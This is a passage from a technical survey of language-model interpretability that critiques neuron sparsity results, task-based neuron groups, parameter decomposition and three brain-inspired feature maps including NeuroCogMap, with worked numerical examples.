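The 95% figure is easier to achieve on random text, since most of it is unrelated to a given neuron. The substitution test is more demanding because a vague description would produce the wrong values. Writing new text checks the description on inputs that the description's author never saw.

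*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by pseudonymous researchers on the forum LessWrong, examines whether the sparsity result holds for other models. It keeps Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within it. The share of neurons needed falls as models get bigger. In Gemma 3, for example, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is still about 20 times as high.

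| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's sparsity figure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together instead would lower the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

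The router may explain some of the tidiness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the explanation may not apply there.

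These counts make it doubtful that reading neurons one at a time will explain what a large model is doing. They don't refute the claim that single neurons are readable, since a model could use 286,000 perfectly readable neurons on a token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a related concern by recalling that the field began as a way to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody had foreseen. A small average rise in loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about such situations, because the 92% of activations that hardly matter on that text might include the ones that matter on an unusual prompt.

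### A neuron's address and its label

A neuron's label can be badly wrong even though its location is certain. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from their work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the token "John" when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automatic activation label doesn't mention John.

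This neuron responds to hacking tools and to Scripture, so by the usual test it is polysemantic. The passages that activate it have little in common, and a label drawn from them doesn't describe what the neuron does. Its output is easier to interpret, because what it adds to the residual stream serves a single function. The relevant activations are negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector, which someone looking only at strong positive activations would also miss.

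*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that many disputes in the field come from mixing up different criteria for monosemanticity. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic because it responds to coherent inputs, has a short description, or plays a single causal role, or because nobody can split it into smaller components. The John neuron meets the causal criterion but not the input criterion. Two groups using different criteria could report very different shares of readable neurons in the same model without either being wrong.

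Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions. That possibility matters for gated neurons, whose positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions.

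They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were less localised, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A map of neurons could therefore show several routes to a fact but would seldom show the fact in a single place.

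In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Without further training, neurons chosen by their labels and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

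The John neuron stays where it was on the map if someone corrects its label, but relabeling a dictionary feature may not be enough, because the feature's direction might not have been a unit of the model in the first place. Two researchers who disagree about a neuron can also be sure they are discussing the same thing, which they can't be if they are comparing features from separately trained dictionaries.

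### Groups of neurons chosen by task

If there are too many neurons to study one by one, researchers can group them. Neuroscientists do this in the brain with a standard method called the functional localiser. To find language areas, for example, they compare a person's brain activity when reading sentences and when reading lists of made-up words, then select the places with the largest difference.

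AlKhamissi and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, applied this method to language models in 2025. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), they found neurons selective for language and showed that language tasks depended on them, but their results for reasoning were mixed.

A localiser selects neurons by their activity, so it can pick up neurons that respond to sentences without affecting the answer. Han's team at MIT instead estimated each neuron's effect. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave every neuron a score:

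$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each problem, and $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Suppose the activation is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative, and small increases in activation widen the gap at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The attribution is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron that responds strongly but equally to both problems scores zero, and so does one whose activation changes without affecting the gap.

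Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different brain networks in people. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Overlap here is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set, so two sets of 1,000 neurons would share about 229 neurons at 12.9% and 58 at 3.0%. Most of the important neurons therefore differ from task to task, even within a domain.

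The team next replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values on the alternative problem, and measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks:

| Neurons chosen for | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

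Over all pairs of tasks, the average is 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points between domains. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight would reduce that average to about 19 points. The separation is still clear, but it is much stronger for language and arithmetic than for reasoning about people.

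The neurons may simply reflect subject matter, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention feelings. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, offers some evidence against this, because it separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. It isn't a perfect control, though, since it differs from the newer models in many ways besides reasoning ability. Han and colleagues also report that the overlap carries information beyond the similarity of the prompts.

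This is better evidence than the Donkey Kong transistors in the microprocessor experiment, because the neurons that Han's team chose for one task also mattered for other tasks in the same domain. But the four groups are still functional units made of structural parts. Each neuron has a fixed position in the network, but whether it belongs to the "physical reasoning" group depends on the tasks and the 0.1% cutoff. The study doesn't show that neurons in a group are more closely connected to one another than to other neurons.

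The groups also do not occupy separate regions. Neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons are also common in early ones. The comparison with the brain is looser than the title suggests, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tried on people in a scanner. Han and colleagues assigned them to brain networks based on general knowledge of those networks.

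### Running the middle layers twice

Layers are the least controversial parts of a transformer. Ng's "LLM Neuroanatomy" (March 2026) reports that a model scored better on benchmarks when it ran seven of its middle layers twice in a row, with no change to its weights. On an anatomical reading, those seven layers work together as something like an organ, and running it twice helps the model.

Repeating layers could also help simply by giving the model more steps, since every layer adds a correction to the residual stream and the model may improve its answer gradually over many layers. Suppose the stream is one number, the right answer is 8, and a block of layers moves the stream halfway to the answer. If the stream starts at 0, one pass moves it to 4 and a second moves it to 6. The second pass helps even though the block has no special function, and repeating any neighbouring block that also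 moved the stream halfway would help just as much.

Testing the block's borders could distinguish the two explanations. If seven particular layers form a unit, shifting the repeated section by one layer should lose most of the benefit, and the same borders should work on tasks that weren't used to choose them. If the layers make gradual corrections, repeating nearby sections of similar length should help about as much. A higher benchmark score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the second pass through a block also gives it inputs it never received in training.

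### Clusters of connected neurons

Researchers can also group neurons by how they are connected, without choosing tasks first. Before the current interest in dictionaries, researchers treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points joined by lines whose strengths were the sizes of the weights. They looked for clusters of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Hod, Casper and colleagues did this in *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which Han and colleagues cite, among other works, for the idea that training sometimes produces modules.

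A common measure of a division into clusters $A$ and $B$ is the normalised cut:

$$\text{Ncut} = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

The cut is the total strength of the connections between the clusters. A cluster's volume is the sum of the strengths of all the connections at each of its neurons. In an invented network, neurons a and b connect to c and d in the next layer, with strengths of 5 for a–c, 4 for b–d, and 1 for both a–d and b–c. Grouping a with c and b with d gives a cut of 2 and volumes of 12 and 10, so the measure is 2/12 + 2/10, or about 0.37. Grouping a with d and b with c gives 9/11 + 9/11, or about 1.64. The first division is much better, which is easy to see in a network this small but not in one with a million neurons.

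These clusters are structural in a way that Han's groups aren't, because researchers can calculate them without text and they consist of the model's own connections. But doubling a simple neuron's input weights and halving its output weights changes the strengths of the lines without changing the model's behavior. This could change the clusters, unless researchers first put all the neurons on a common scale. In a transformer, neurons in different layers also connect through the residual stream, so the lines would be virtual weights, many of which are interference.

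### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights but doesn't assume that a neuron or a head is the right unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a complete language model for the first time. Bushnaq and Chughtai had earlier argued that dictionaries describe activations, so this paper is an attempt to build an alternative to dictionaries.

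The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece reads the incoming activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can still work if the model uses superposition. $\Delta$ contains whatever the pieces leave out. Training then repeats these steps:

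1. A small second network estimates how important each piece is for the current token, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it fully).
2. The researchers multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full.
3. They run the model with these altered weights and compare its predictions with the original ones. Some of the multipliers are random. An optimisation procedure chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
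4. They adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to keep the predictions close, use as few pieces per token as possible, and make the remainder small.

Deliberately choosing damaging removals catches a mistake that a simpler test would miss. Suppose one piece raises the score of a token by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who removed all the supposedly unused pieces at once would conclude that neither matters. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so this method has to count both as important.

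A further penalty discourages pieces that do several jobs. For a piece that is fully important on $n$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. In these units, one piece for 8 tokens has a penalty of 8 × 3.17 = 25.4, while two pieces for 4 tokens each have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × 2.32 = 18.6. Splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs therefore lowers the penalty.

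A small matrix shows how the method chooses between different ways of dividing the same weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by columns and dividing by rows both reproduce the matrix perfectly.

- If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the column pieces are better. Each input needs one of them, but (0, 1) needs both row pieces.
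- If the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, −3), the row pieces are better. The first row piece gives 3 − 3 = 0 on the second input, so the model needs only the other one. Both column pieces are necessary there.

The weights are identical in the two cases, and how they are divided depends on the data. Parameter decomposition introduces nothing that the model doesn't contain, since the pieces and the remainder always sum to the model's own weights. But it still has the dependence on data that critics object to in dictionaries.

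Bushnaq's group tested the method on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces across 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 pieces were used, and an average of 205 were important for each token. Many have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one piece responds to linking verbs such as "is", and it works with another piece to detect the word "it" followed by a linking verb. Pieces like these typically span several attention heads, which suggests that a map with one label per head would divide the model's computation in the wrong places. The group also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

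The count is one of Linsefors's reasons for doubting superposition among neurons. The model has 4 × 3,072 = 12,288 neurons, which is more than the number of pieces in use, even including those in attention. If the MLPs implemented many more mechanisms than they have neurons, one might expect more pieces. But the argument depends on the decomposition, which could have missed mechanisms or left several of them in one piece.

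How much it misses depends on the test. With every piece at full strength and no remainder, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces that have nonzero importance on each token, the loss is 2.94, as if the model had received about 12% of its training. The second test is more relevant to anyone who wants to explain an answer with those 205 pieces. When the dictionary that Gao's team trained on GPT-4 replaced activations in a single layer, the result was equivalent to about 10% of the training, whereas this method replaces all the network's weights except the token vectors. The comparison is only rough because the two models differ so much in size.

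Stronger attacks also break the decomposition. The divergence between the altered and original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions have little in common. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a correct decomposition should withstand every attack, but this leaves open how much resistance would be enough. Their method balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did when each was trained in its usual way. The overall advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods for the same objectives, although theirs did better on tests it hadn't been trained for.

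Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to help decompose the weights of Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times the size of Bushnaq's. They use the result to recover mechanisms behind a well-studied task, in which the model has to work out that if Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, that person is Mary. Because many decompositions can fit the same weights, they tie each piece to activation features that it reads or writes, and learn the features and the pieces together. This makes the problem manageable at that scale, but a piece of the weights then depends partly on a feature learned from activations, so the questions about training text and random starts apply to it too.

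## Three published maps put through the checks

Some researchers have used brain maps as a template for arranging the features of public dictionaries into lobes, networks and functional systems. Three of the resulting maps start from Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma, so their features have much the same strengths and weaknesses. The maps differ in how the researchers grouped and connected the features, and in how much anatomy the researchers claim to have found.

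### Lobes in Gemma 2

In animal brains, neurons with similar functions tend to lie near one another. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of organization in a feature dictionary by testing whether features active in the same documents also point in similar directions.

The map covers about 16,000 features from the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each, and recorded which features exceeded an activation of 1 in each block. Two features count as co-occurring if both exceed 1 in the same block, even 200 tokens apart, so the method mostly detects shared subject matter.

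They tried five measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient worked best. If $a$ is the number of blocks with both features active, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers with only one active, and $d$ is the number with neither, then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and each of two features is active in 100 of them. By chance, both would be active in about 10 blocks, which gives a phi of 0. If both are active in 60, phi is (60 × 860 − 40 × 40)/90,000, or about 0.56. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which the two features agree, rises only from 0.82 to 0.92, because most of the agreement comes from blocks in which neither feature is active.

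Li's team then used spectral clustering to look for groups with strong internal links and weak links between them. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. The team calls these groups lobes. All five measures produced the code and mathematics lobe.

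None of this used the features' directions, so the team could test in two ways whether the lobes matched those directions. They clustered the features again, using only the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well the two sets of clusters agreed. They also trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest. As baselines, they shuffled the cluster labels for the first test and used random directions for the second. The results beat the baseline by 954 standard deviations in the first test and 74 in the second.

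Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, but these figures don't measure how closely the lobes match the directions. If shuffled labels gave an average agreement of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, an agreement of 0.0954 would be 954 standard deviations above chance, even though a perfect match would be 1.

The baselines are also easy to beat, because an autoencoder partly builds in the link between direction and activity. A feature's encoder row usually resembles its decoder direction, so an input that activates one feature tends to activate others with similar directions. A harder comparison would be a dictionary trained on a copy of Gemma that keeps its trained token embeddings but has its other weights randomised. If the same lobes appeared there, they would mostly reflect which words occur together and how the model represents single words.

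Every feature in the dictionary is a direction in the same space of 2,304 numbers, so the code lobe and the dialogue lobe aren't in separate parts of the model. Rotating the model doesn't change the angles between features, which makes them more meaningful than coordinates. But features can be close for uninteresting reasons. Elsewhere in the study, the team found that the largest source of variation among differences between word vectors in layer 0 was mainly word length.

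The lobes are convincing as a functional map of one dictionary, and Li and colleagues don't claim much more than that. They describe their analogies with atoms, brains and galaxies as playful and "not meant to be precise", and they leave open why the structure forms. They didn't look for the lobes in a second dictionary trained from another random start, compare them with Gemma's own weights, or remove a lobe to see what the model could no longer do.

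### A connectome of co-active features

"Connectome" is a stronger word than "lobe", because it normally means a wiring diagram. Deng and Jin used it in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* (2026) for networks of features that are active together. They took transcoders with 16,384 features for each MLP layer of two small Gemma 3 models (270 million and 1 billion parameters). They then ran a million tokens of educational web text through the models and built a separate co-activation network for each layer.

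They report that both models have four properties of cortical networks, at similar values:

- small-world topology, meaning tight local clusters with short paths between them
- communities of closely linked features
- hubs, which are a few features with a very large number of links
- a dissociation between structure and function

They also report that the hubs and communities have interpretable meanings, and suggest that learning to predict web text pushes a model towards a network organisation like that of the cortex.

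The fourth property is puzzling. In neuroscience, it would mean that nerve fibres and correlated activity don't match. Deng and Jin's abstract describes the links only as co-activation and doesn't define structure. Within one layer, structure can't mean wiring, because a transcoder's features, like the neurons of an MLP layer, aren't connected to one another. It could mean the shape of the co-activation network or the similarity of the features' directions, but neither is a wiring diagram of the model.

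Deng and Jin also describe coupling between layers. If they calculated it from weights, it could be structural, and "connectome" would describe that coupling much better than it describes the networks within each layer.

Other researchers distinguish between the two kinds of graph. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "functional connectivity" for graphs of co-active neurons. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) has one graph of concepts that tend to occur together and a separate mechanism graph that links each transcoder feature to the features it reads from and writes to.

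A real comparison of structure and function is possible when the units have wiring between them. A different team, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, made one for attention heads. Part of their structural measure is

$$SC_V(A \to B) = \lVert W_{OV}^{A}\,W_{OV}^{B} \rVert_F$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the fixed matrix that a head applies to what it reads, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is large if a later head B passes on much of what an earlier head A can write. Similar terms measure A's influence on B's queries and keys, and all of them can be computed without running any text through the model. For the functional measure, the team recorded the length of the vector that each head writes on each token and calculated how closely the lengths for each pair of heads rise and fall together. They first removed the part explained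 by the length of the residual stream, since every head reads from that stream.

They could then correlate the two sets of connections. A correlation of 1 would mean that activity matches the wiring, and 0 that they are unrelated. They also checked the functional measure against the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B, in which groups of four heads share key and value weights. Functional connections averaged 0.36 in strength within these groups and 0.18 between heads of different groups in the same layer.

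Deng and Jin's other three properties depend heavily on the baseline. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper on importing the tools of network neuroscience, gives the usual measure of small-world structure:

$$\sigma = \frac{C/C_{rand}}{L/L_{rand}}$$

$C$ measures how often two neighbours of a feature are also neighbours of each other, and $L$ is the average number of steps between features. The other two values are the same measures for randomised networks. In an invented example, clustering is 0.4 in the feature network and 0.02 in the randomised ones, and path length is 3 and 2.5 respectively, so σ is 20/1.2, or about 17. A network counts as small-world if σ is well above 1.

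Co-activation networks tend to have high clustering whatever the model is doing. Five features that are all active on recipes will have ten links among them, even if none affects another. When links are based on correlation, some clustering is mathematically necessary. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can't be lower than 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. A network with the same number of links placed at random has no such constraint, so it is a weak baseline.

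*A Path Already Walked* recommends baselines that preserve the number of links, how many each unit has, and the order of the layers. It argues that claims about small worlds and modules "mainly report preprocessing choices" without a clear statement of the units, links, prompts and baseline. For Deng and Jin's networks, two more controls would help. One is a transcoder trained on a randomised Gemma, and the other is a network of the words that occur together in the same million tokens, which requires no model.

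A million tokens is also a small sample for rare features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would be active about ten times, which is too few to say much about its links.

Some of the units may be better founded than the links between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features, including some for Gemma 3 1B, are nearly copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a near copy only if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron. Such a feature stands for a real part of the model.

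### How NeuroCogMap groups features

Sun, Lu and colleagues published the most ambitious of the three maps in July 2026, in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They divide features into 270 groups called parcels, the neuroscientists' word for areas in a brain atlas. They link the parcels to 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning, and arrange the capabilities in a four-level hierarchy. They also connect the parcels with what they call a structural connectome.

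The capabilities and their benchmarks came from 5,683 papers about language models. The researchers ran questions and answers from these benchmarks through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged each feature's activation over every sentence of the answers. Gemma 2 2B, the main model, has a residual-stream dictionary of 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers, so they started with 425,984 features.

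Next they removed the features that were active in too few sentences, which for Gemma meant 3% or less. This excludes rare features by design, so nobody should read the map as complete. They also scored how selective each remaining feature $x$ was:

$$G(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(|x|)^2}{\text{mean}(x^2)}$$

A feature that is equally active on every sentence scores 0. One with an activation of 10 on a tenth of the sentences and 0 on the rest scores 1 − 1²/10 = 0.9. For Gemma 2 2B, they kept the more selective half of the features.

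They then compressed the features' activation profiles and assigned each feature $j$ to the parcel $p$ with the lowest cost:

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01\sum_{\ell} r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's profile, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average profile, $\ell_j$ is the feature's layer, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features in layer $\ell$. The first term is low when the feature and the parcel respond to the same sentences. The second term adds 0.01 for each layer of average distance between them.

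Consider a feature in layer 10 and two parcels. Parcel A's features are all in layer 15, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6, so its cost is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. Parcel B's features are all in layer 10, and its similarity is 0.5, so its cost is 0.50. The feature joins A despite the five layers between them. If A were in layer 25, its cost would be 0.55 and the feature would join B.

The layer term is small but not negligible, since it can reach 0.25 in a model with 26 layers. It is the only architectural information in the grouping, which otherwise depends on what the features respond to and does not use the model's weights. The resulting parcels can span much of the model. One, called Contradiction Analysis, has features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

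To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and scored each on three measures combined. They gave 40% of the weight to a standard statistic for how distinct the clusters are, 30% to the quality of the parcels' written descriptions, and 30% to how little the descriptions repeat one another. A language model helped judge the last two. Before combining the measures, the team rescaled each one to run from 0 for the lowest value among the candidates to 1 for the highest. The combined score peaked at 0.771, with 270 parcels.

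Sixty percent of this score depends on descriptions, so 270 partly reflects how many groups a language model can describe well without repetition. Sun's team says it used these judgements only to choose the level of detail, not to validate the atlas. It interprets the peak as a sign of organisation at an intermediate scale, but 270 is close to the top of the range, and the team compared nothing above 300.

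The team also repeated the clustering with 16 combinations of settings for the compression and the number of iterations, which tests only the last step. A new random start could have produced different features, and the same clustering procedure might not have grouped them into the same parcels.

### What the parcels respond to

The researchers took the ten texts that most activated each parcel and compared their meanings using an embedding model. The average similarity was 0.638 between texts from the same parcel and 0.433 between texts from different parcels. Their test statistic, 36,585, is the highest possible for 270 parcels (270 × 271/2), so for every parcel, the texts were more similar to each other than to texts from other parcels.

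That consistency is impressive, but the method makes it likely by grouping features that respond to the same sentences. The texts that activate the features in a parcel most should therefore resemble one another. Parcels made from a randomised model might also pass this test.

A better test used 40 datasets that hadn't contributed to the descriptions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, used the descriptions of the most likely parcels to predict how active each would be on new examples. Its predictions matched the real activity better than predictions for random clusters or neuron-based groups, and better than predictions made from keywords alone. This supports the response claim for parcels. It is also some evidence against the view that neurons are at least as easy to describe as features, though only for this way of grouping and describing them.

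The researchers compared two models by matching their parcels on written descriptions. Their matching score gave 40% weight to an embedding model's similarity score and 60% to GPT-OSS-20B's judgement of whether the functions were alike. They then reported that matched parcels were more likely than random pairs to have identical or partly similar functions. This result adds very little, because they had selected the pairs for similar functions.

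They also checked whether a parcel's activity predicted its match's activity on new examples, and found that it did so better than in random pairs. This test doesn't depend on the descriptions, but in any two competent models, parcels described as retrieving geographical facts will both be active on geography questions. The match shows that both models respond differently to geography than to other subjects, but not that they have a corresponding part.

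Other results have even less to do with anatomy. Parcel activity predicted people's brain responses to stories with an average correlation of 0.407, compared with 0.367 for the best of the other methods, which used Gemma's ordinary activations. This is useful for neuroscience, but a set of numbers can predict brain activity even if they don't correspond to the model's parts.

To support the hierarchy, the team trained small new models on invented facts about people and found that practice at simple recall helped the models learn two-step reasoning. The experiment was about the order in which models learn skills and didn't involve the 270 parcels.

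### Steering and suppressing parcels

The intervention tests change a whole parcel at once. At each layer, the researchers add the decoder directions of all the parcel's features to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \gamma\sum_{f} m_f\,d_f$$

$m_f$ is the highest activation they had recorded for feature $f$. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5 to strengthen a parcel and to −1 to suppress it.

Suppression of this kind is much more drastic than ablation. Suppose a feature has a recorded maximum of 10 and is active at 2. Ablation would subtract 2 times its direction, while NeuroCogMap's suppression subtracts 10 times its direction, which leaves the feature's contribution at −8. If the feature is inactive, ablation changes nothing, but suppression still subtracts the full 10. Suppressing a parcel can therefore make the model worse at a task even if the model wasn't using that parcel.

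Sun and colleagues found that suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones. Two features of the design weaken this result. The links were partly based on how much steering a parcel had changed this probability, so the test mainly shows that the effect recurs. Sun and colleagues also chose the control parcels at random from those with weaker links, without matching them for the length of the added vector. Strongly linked parcels also tend to be very active on the task, and these may well receive larger changes.

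The test of individual parcels is even easier to pass. The researchers strengthened one parcel and measured whether the answer became more similar to the parcel's description. When they tried several strengths, they excluded answers that hadn't changed and kept the highest score. If steering had no systematic effect, and each of four strengths had an independent 50% chance of raising the similarity, the highest score would still be an improvement in 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of cases. Answers at different strengths aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but successes on this test should still be compared with the results of equally large random changes.

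The practical interventions are more persuasive. For problems such as hallucination and failure to refuse harmful requests, the team compared parcel activity in good and bad answers. It then strengthened up to three parcels that were too quiet in the bad answers and suppressed up to three that were too active. It chose the overall strength on separate validation data. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. (A model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score 100%.)

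Gemma 2 2B's share of unbiased answers rose from 58.3% to 84.5% on four parts of BBQ, a test of social bias. Gemma 2 9B started with higher scores and had mixed results, including a fall from 88.4% to 84.8% on questions about disability.

The team also used the parcels to detect these problems in finished answers. For hallucination, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.681 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.840 in Gemma 2 9B, better than the alternatives they tried. For bias, the parcels scored 1.000 and 0.992, but ordinary probes of the activations did almost as well without a map, scoring 0.999 and 0.991. Overall, the map appears useful for finding directions that matter.

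### NeuroCogMap's structural connectome

The grouping is functional, so any claim to structure rests on the connections. For a feature $f$ and a feature $g$ in a later layer, Sun and colleagues calculate a normalised product of the earlier decoder direction and the later encoder row. They then average over all such pairs between two parcels:

$$S(p,q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f,g}\hat{d}_f\cdot\hat{e}_g$$

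The sum covers the $N$ pairs in which the feature from parcel $p$ is in an earlier layer than the feature from parcel $q$, and the hats mean that each direction is scaled to length 1. (The published formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

Each term is a virtual weight divided by the lengths of its two vectors. If $d_f = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_g = (2, 1)$, the virtual weight is 2 and the normalised product is about 0.89. Scaling the encoder row $e_g$ up to $(20, 10)$ would raise the virtual weight to 20 but leave the normalised product at 0.89. The connectome therefore measures how well two directions line up, but not how strongly one feature affects the other.

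Averaging loses more information. Suppose two parcels have 100 features each, which gives 10,000 pairs with one feature from each parcel, and every feature in the first parcel is in an earlier layer than every feature in the second.

| | Individual connections | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of parcels | 20 at 0.9, the other 9,980 at 0 | 0.0018 |
| Second pair of parcels | All 10,000 at 0.002 | 0.0020 |
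| Third pair of parcels | 5,000 at 0.5 and 5,000 at −0.5 | 0 |

The second pair of parcels has the strongest connection on the map, although no feature in one parcel has a noticeable link to any feature in the other. The first pair has 20 very strong links but ranks below the second. The third pair appears to have no connection. This matters for the published results because the team counts each parcel's connections using only the strongest 10% of the averages by absolute size.

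A little algebra shows what the average measures. When every feature in $p$ comes before every feature in $q$,

$$\frac{1}{|F_p||F_q|}\sum_{f,g}\hat{d}_f\cdot\hat{e}_g = \bar{d}_p\cdot\bar{e}_q$$

where $F_p$ and $F_q$ are the two sets of features, $\bar{d}_p$ is the average direction that the first parcel writes, and $\bar{e}_q$ is the average direction that the second one reads. Whatever distinguishes the features within a parcel from one another disappears. If two features write along (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is (0, 0), and the parcel has no outgoing connections on this measure, however well other features read from it.

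A further problem is that each of NeuroCogMap's dictionaries rebuilds the whole residual stream. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* explains that virtual weights add up to a later feature's input if the vector that feature reads is the sum of the vectors that the earlier dictionaries rebuild. NeuroCogMap's dictionaries don't meet this condition. If the same "French text" direction is active at strength 3 in ten successive layers, adding the ten contributions would give 30, but the stream contains only 3. The connections therefore mainly show which directions persist from layer to layer.

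The formula covers only the direct route along the stream at one token. It leaves out the paths through MLP neurons and attention heads, where a transformer does its computing, including a feature's influence on which tokens a head reads from. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, Llama 3.1 8B has to get from Texas to Austin. A "Texas" feature and a later "Austin" feature could have perpendicular directions, and therefore a connection of 0 on this map, even if neurons between them use the first to produce the second. The omission is greater for Gemma 2 9B, because its map uses dictionaries only at layers 9, 20 and 31, so every connection skips at least eleven layers of heads and neurons.

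The formula also uses only the autoencoders' directions and none of the language model's own weights.

Most of the "circuits" that Sun and colleagues describe aren't based on this connectome. To study hallucination, for example, they correlate the activity of parcels across the tokens of an answer and compare truthful answers with false ones. They acknowledge that such correlations don't establish directed influence, so they use the connectome to help interpret the results.

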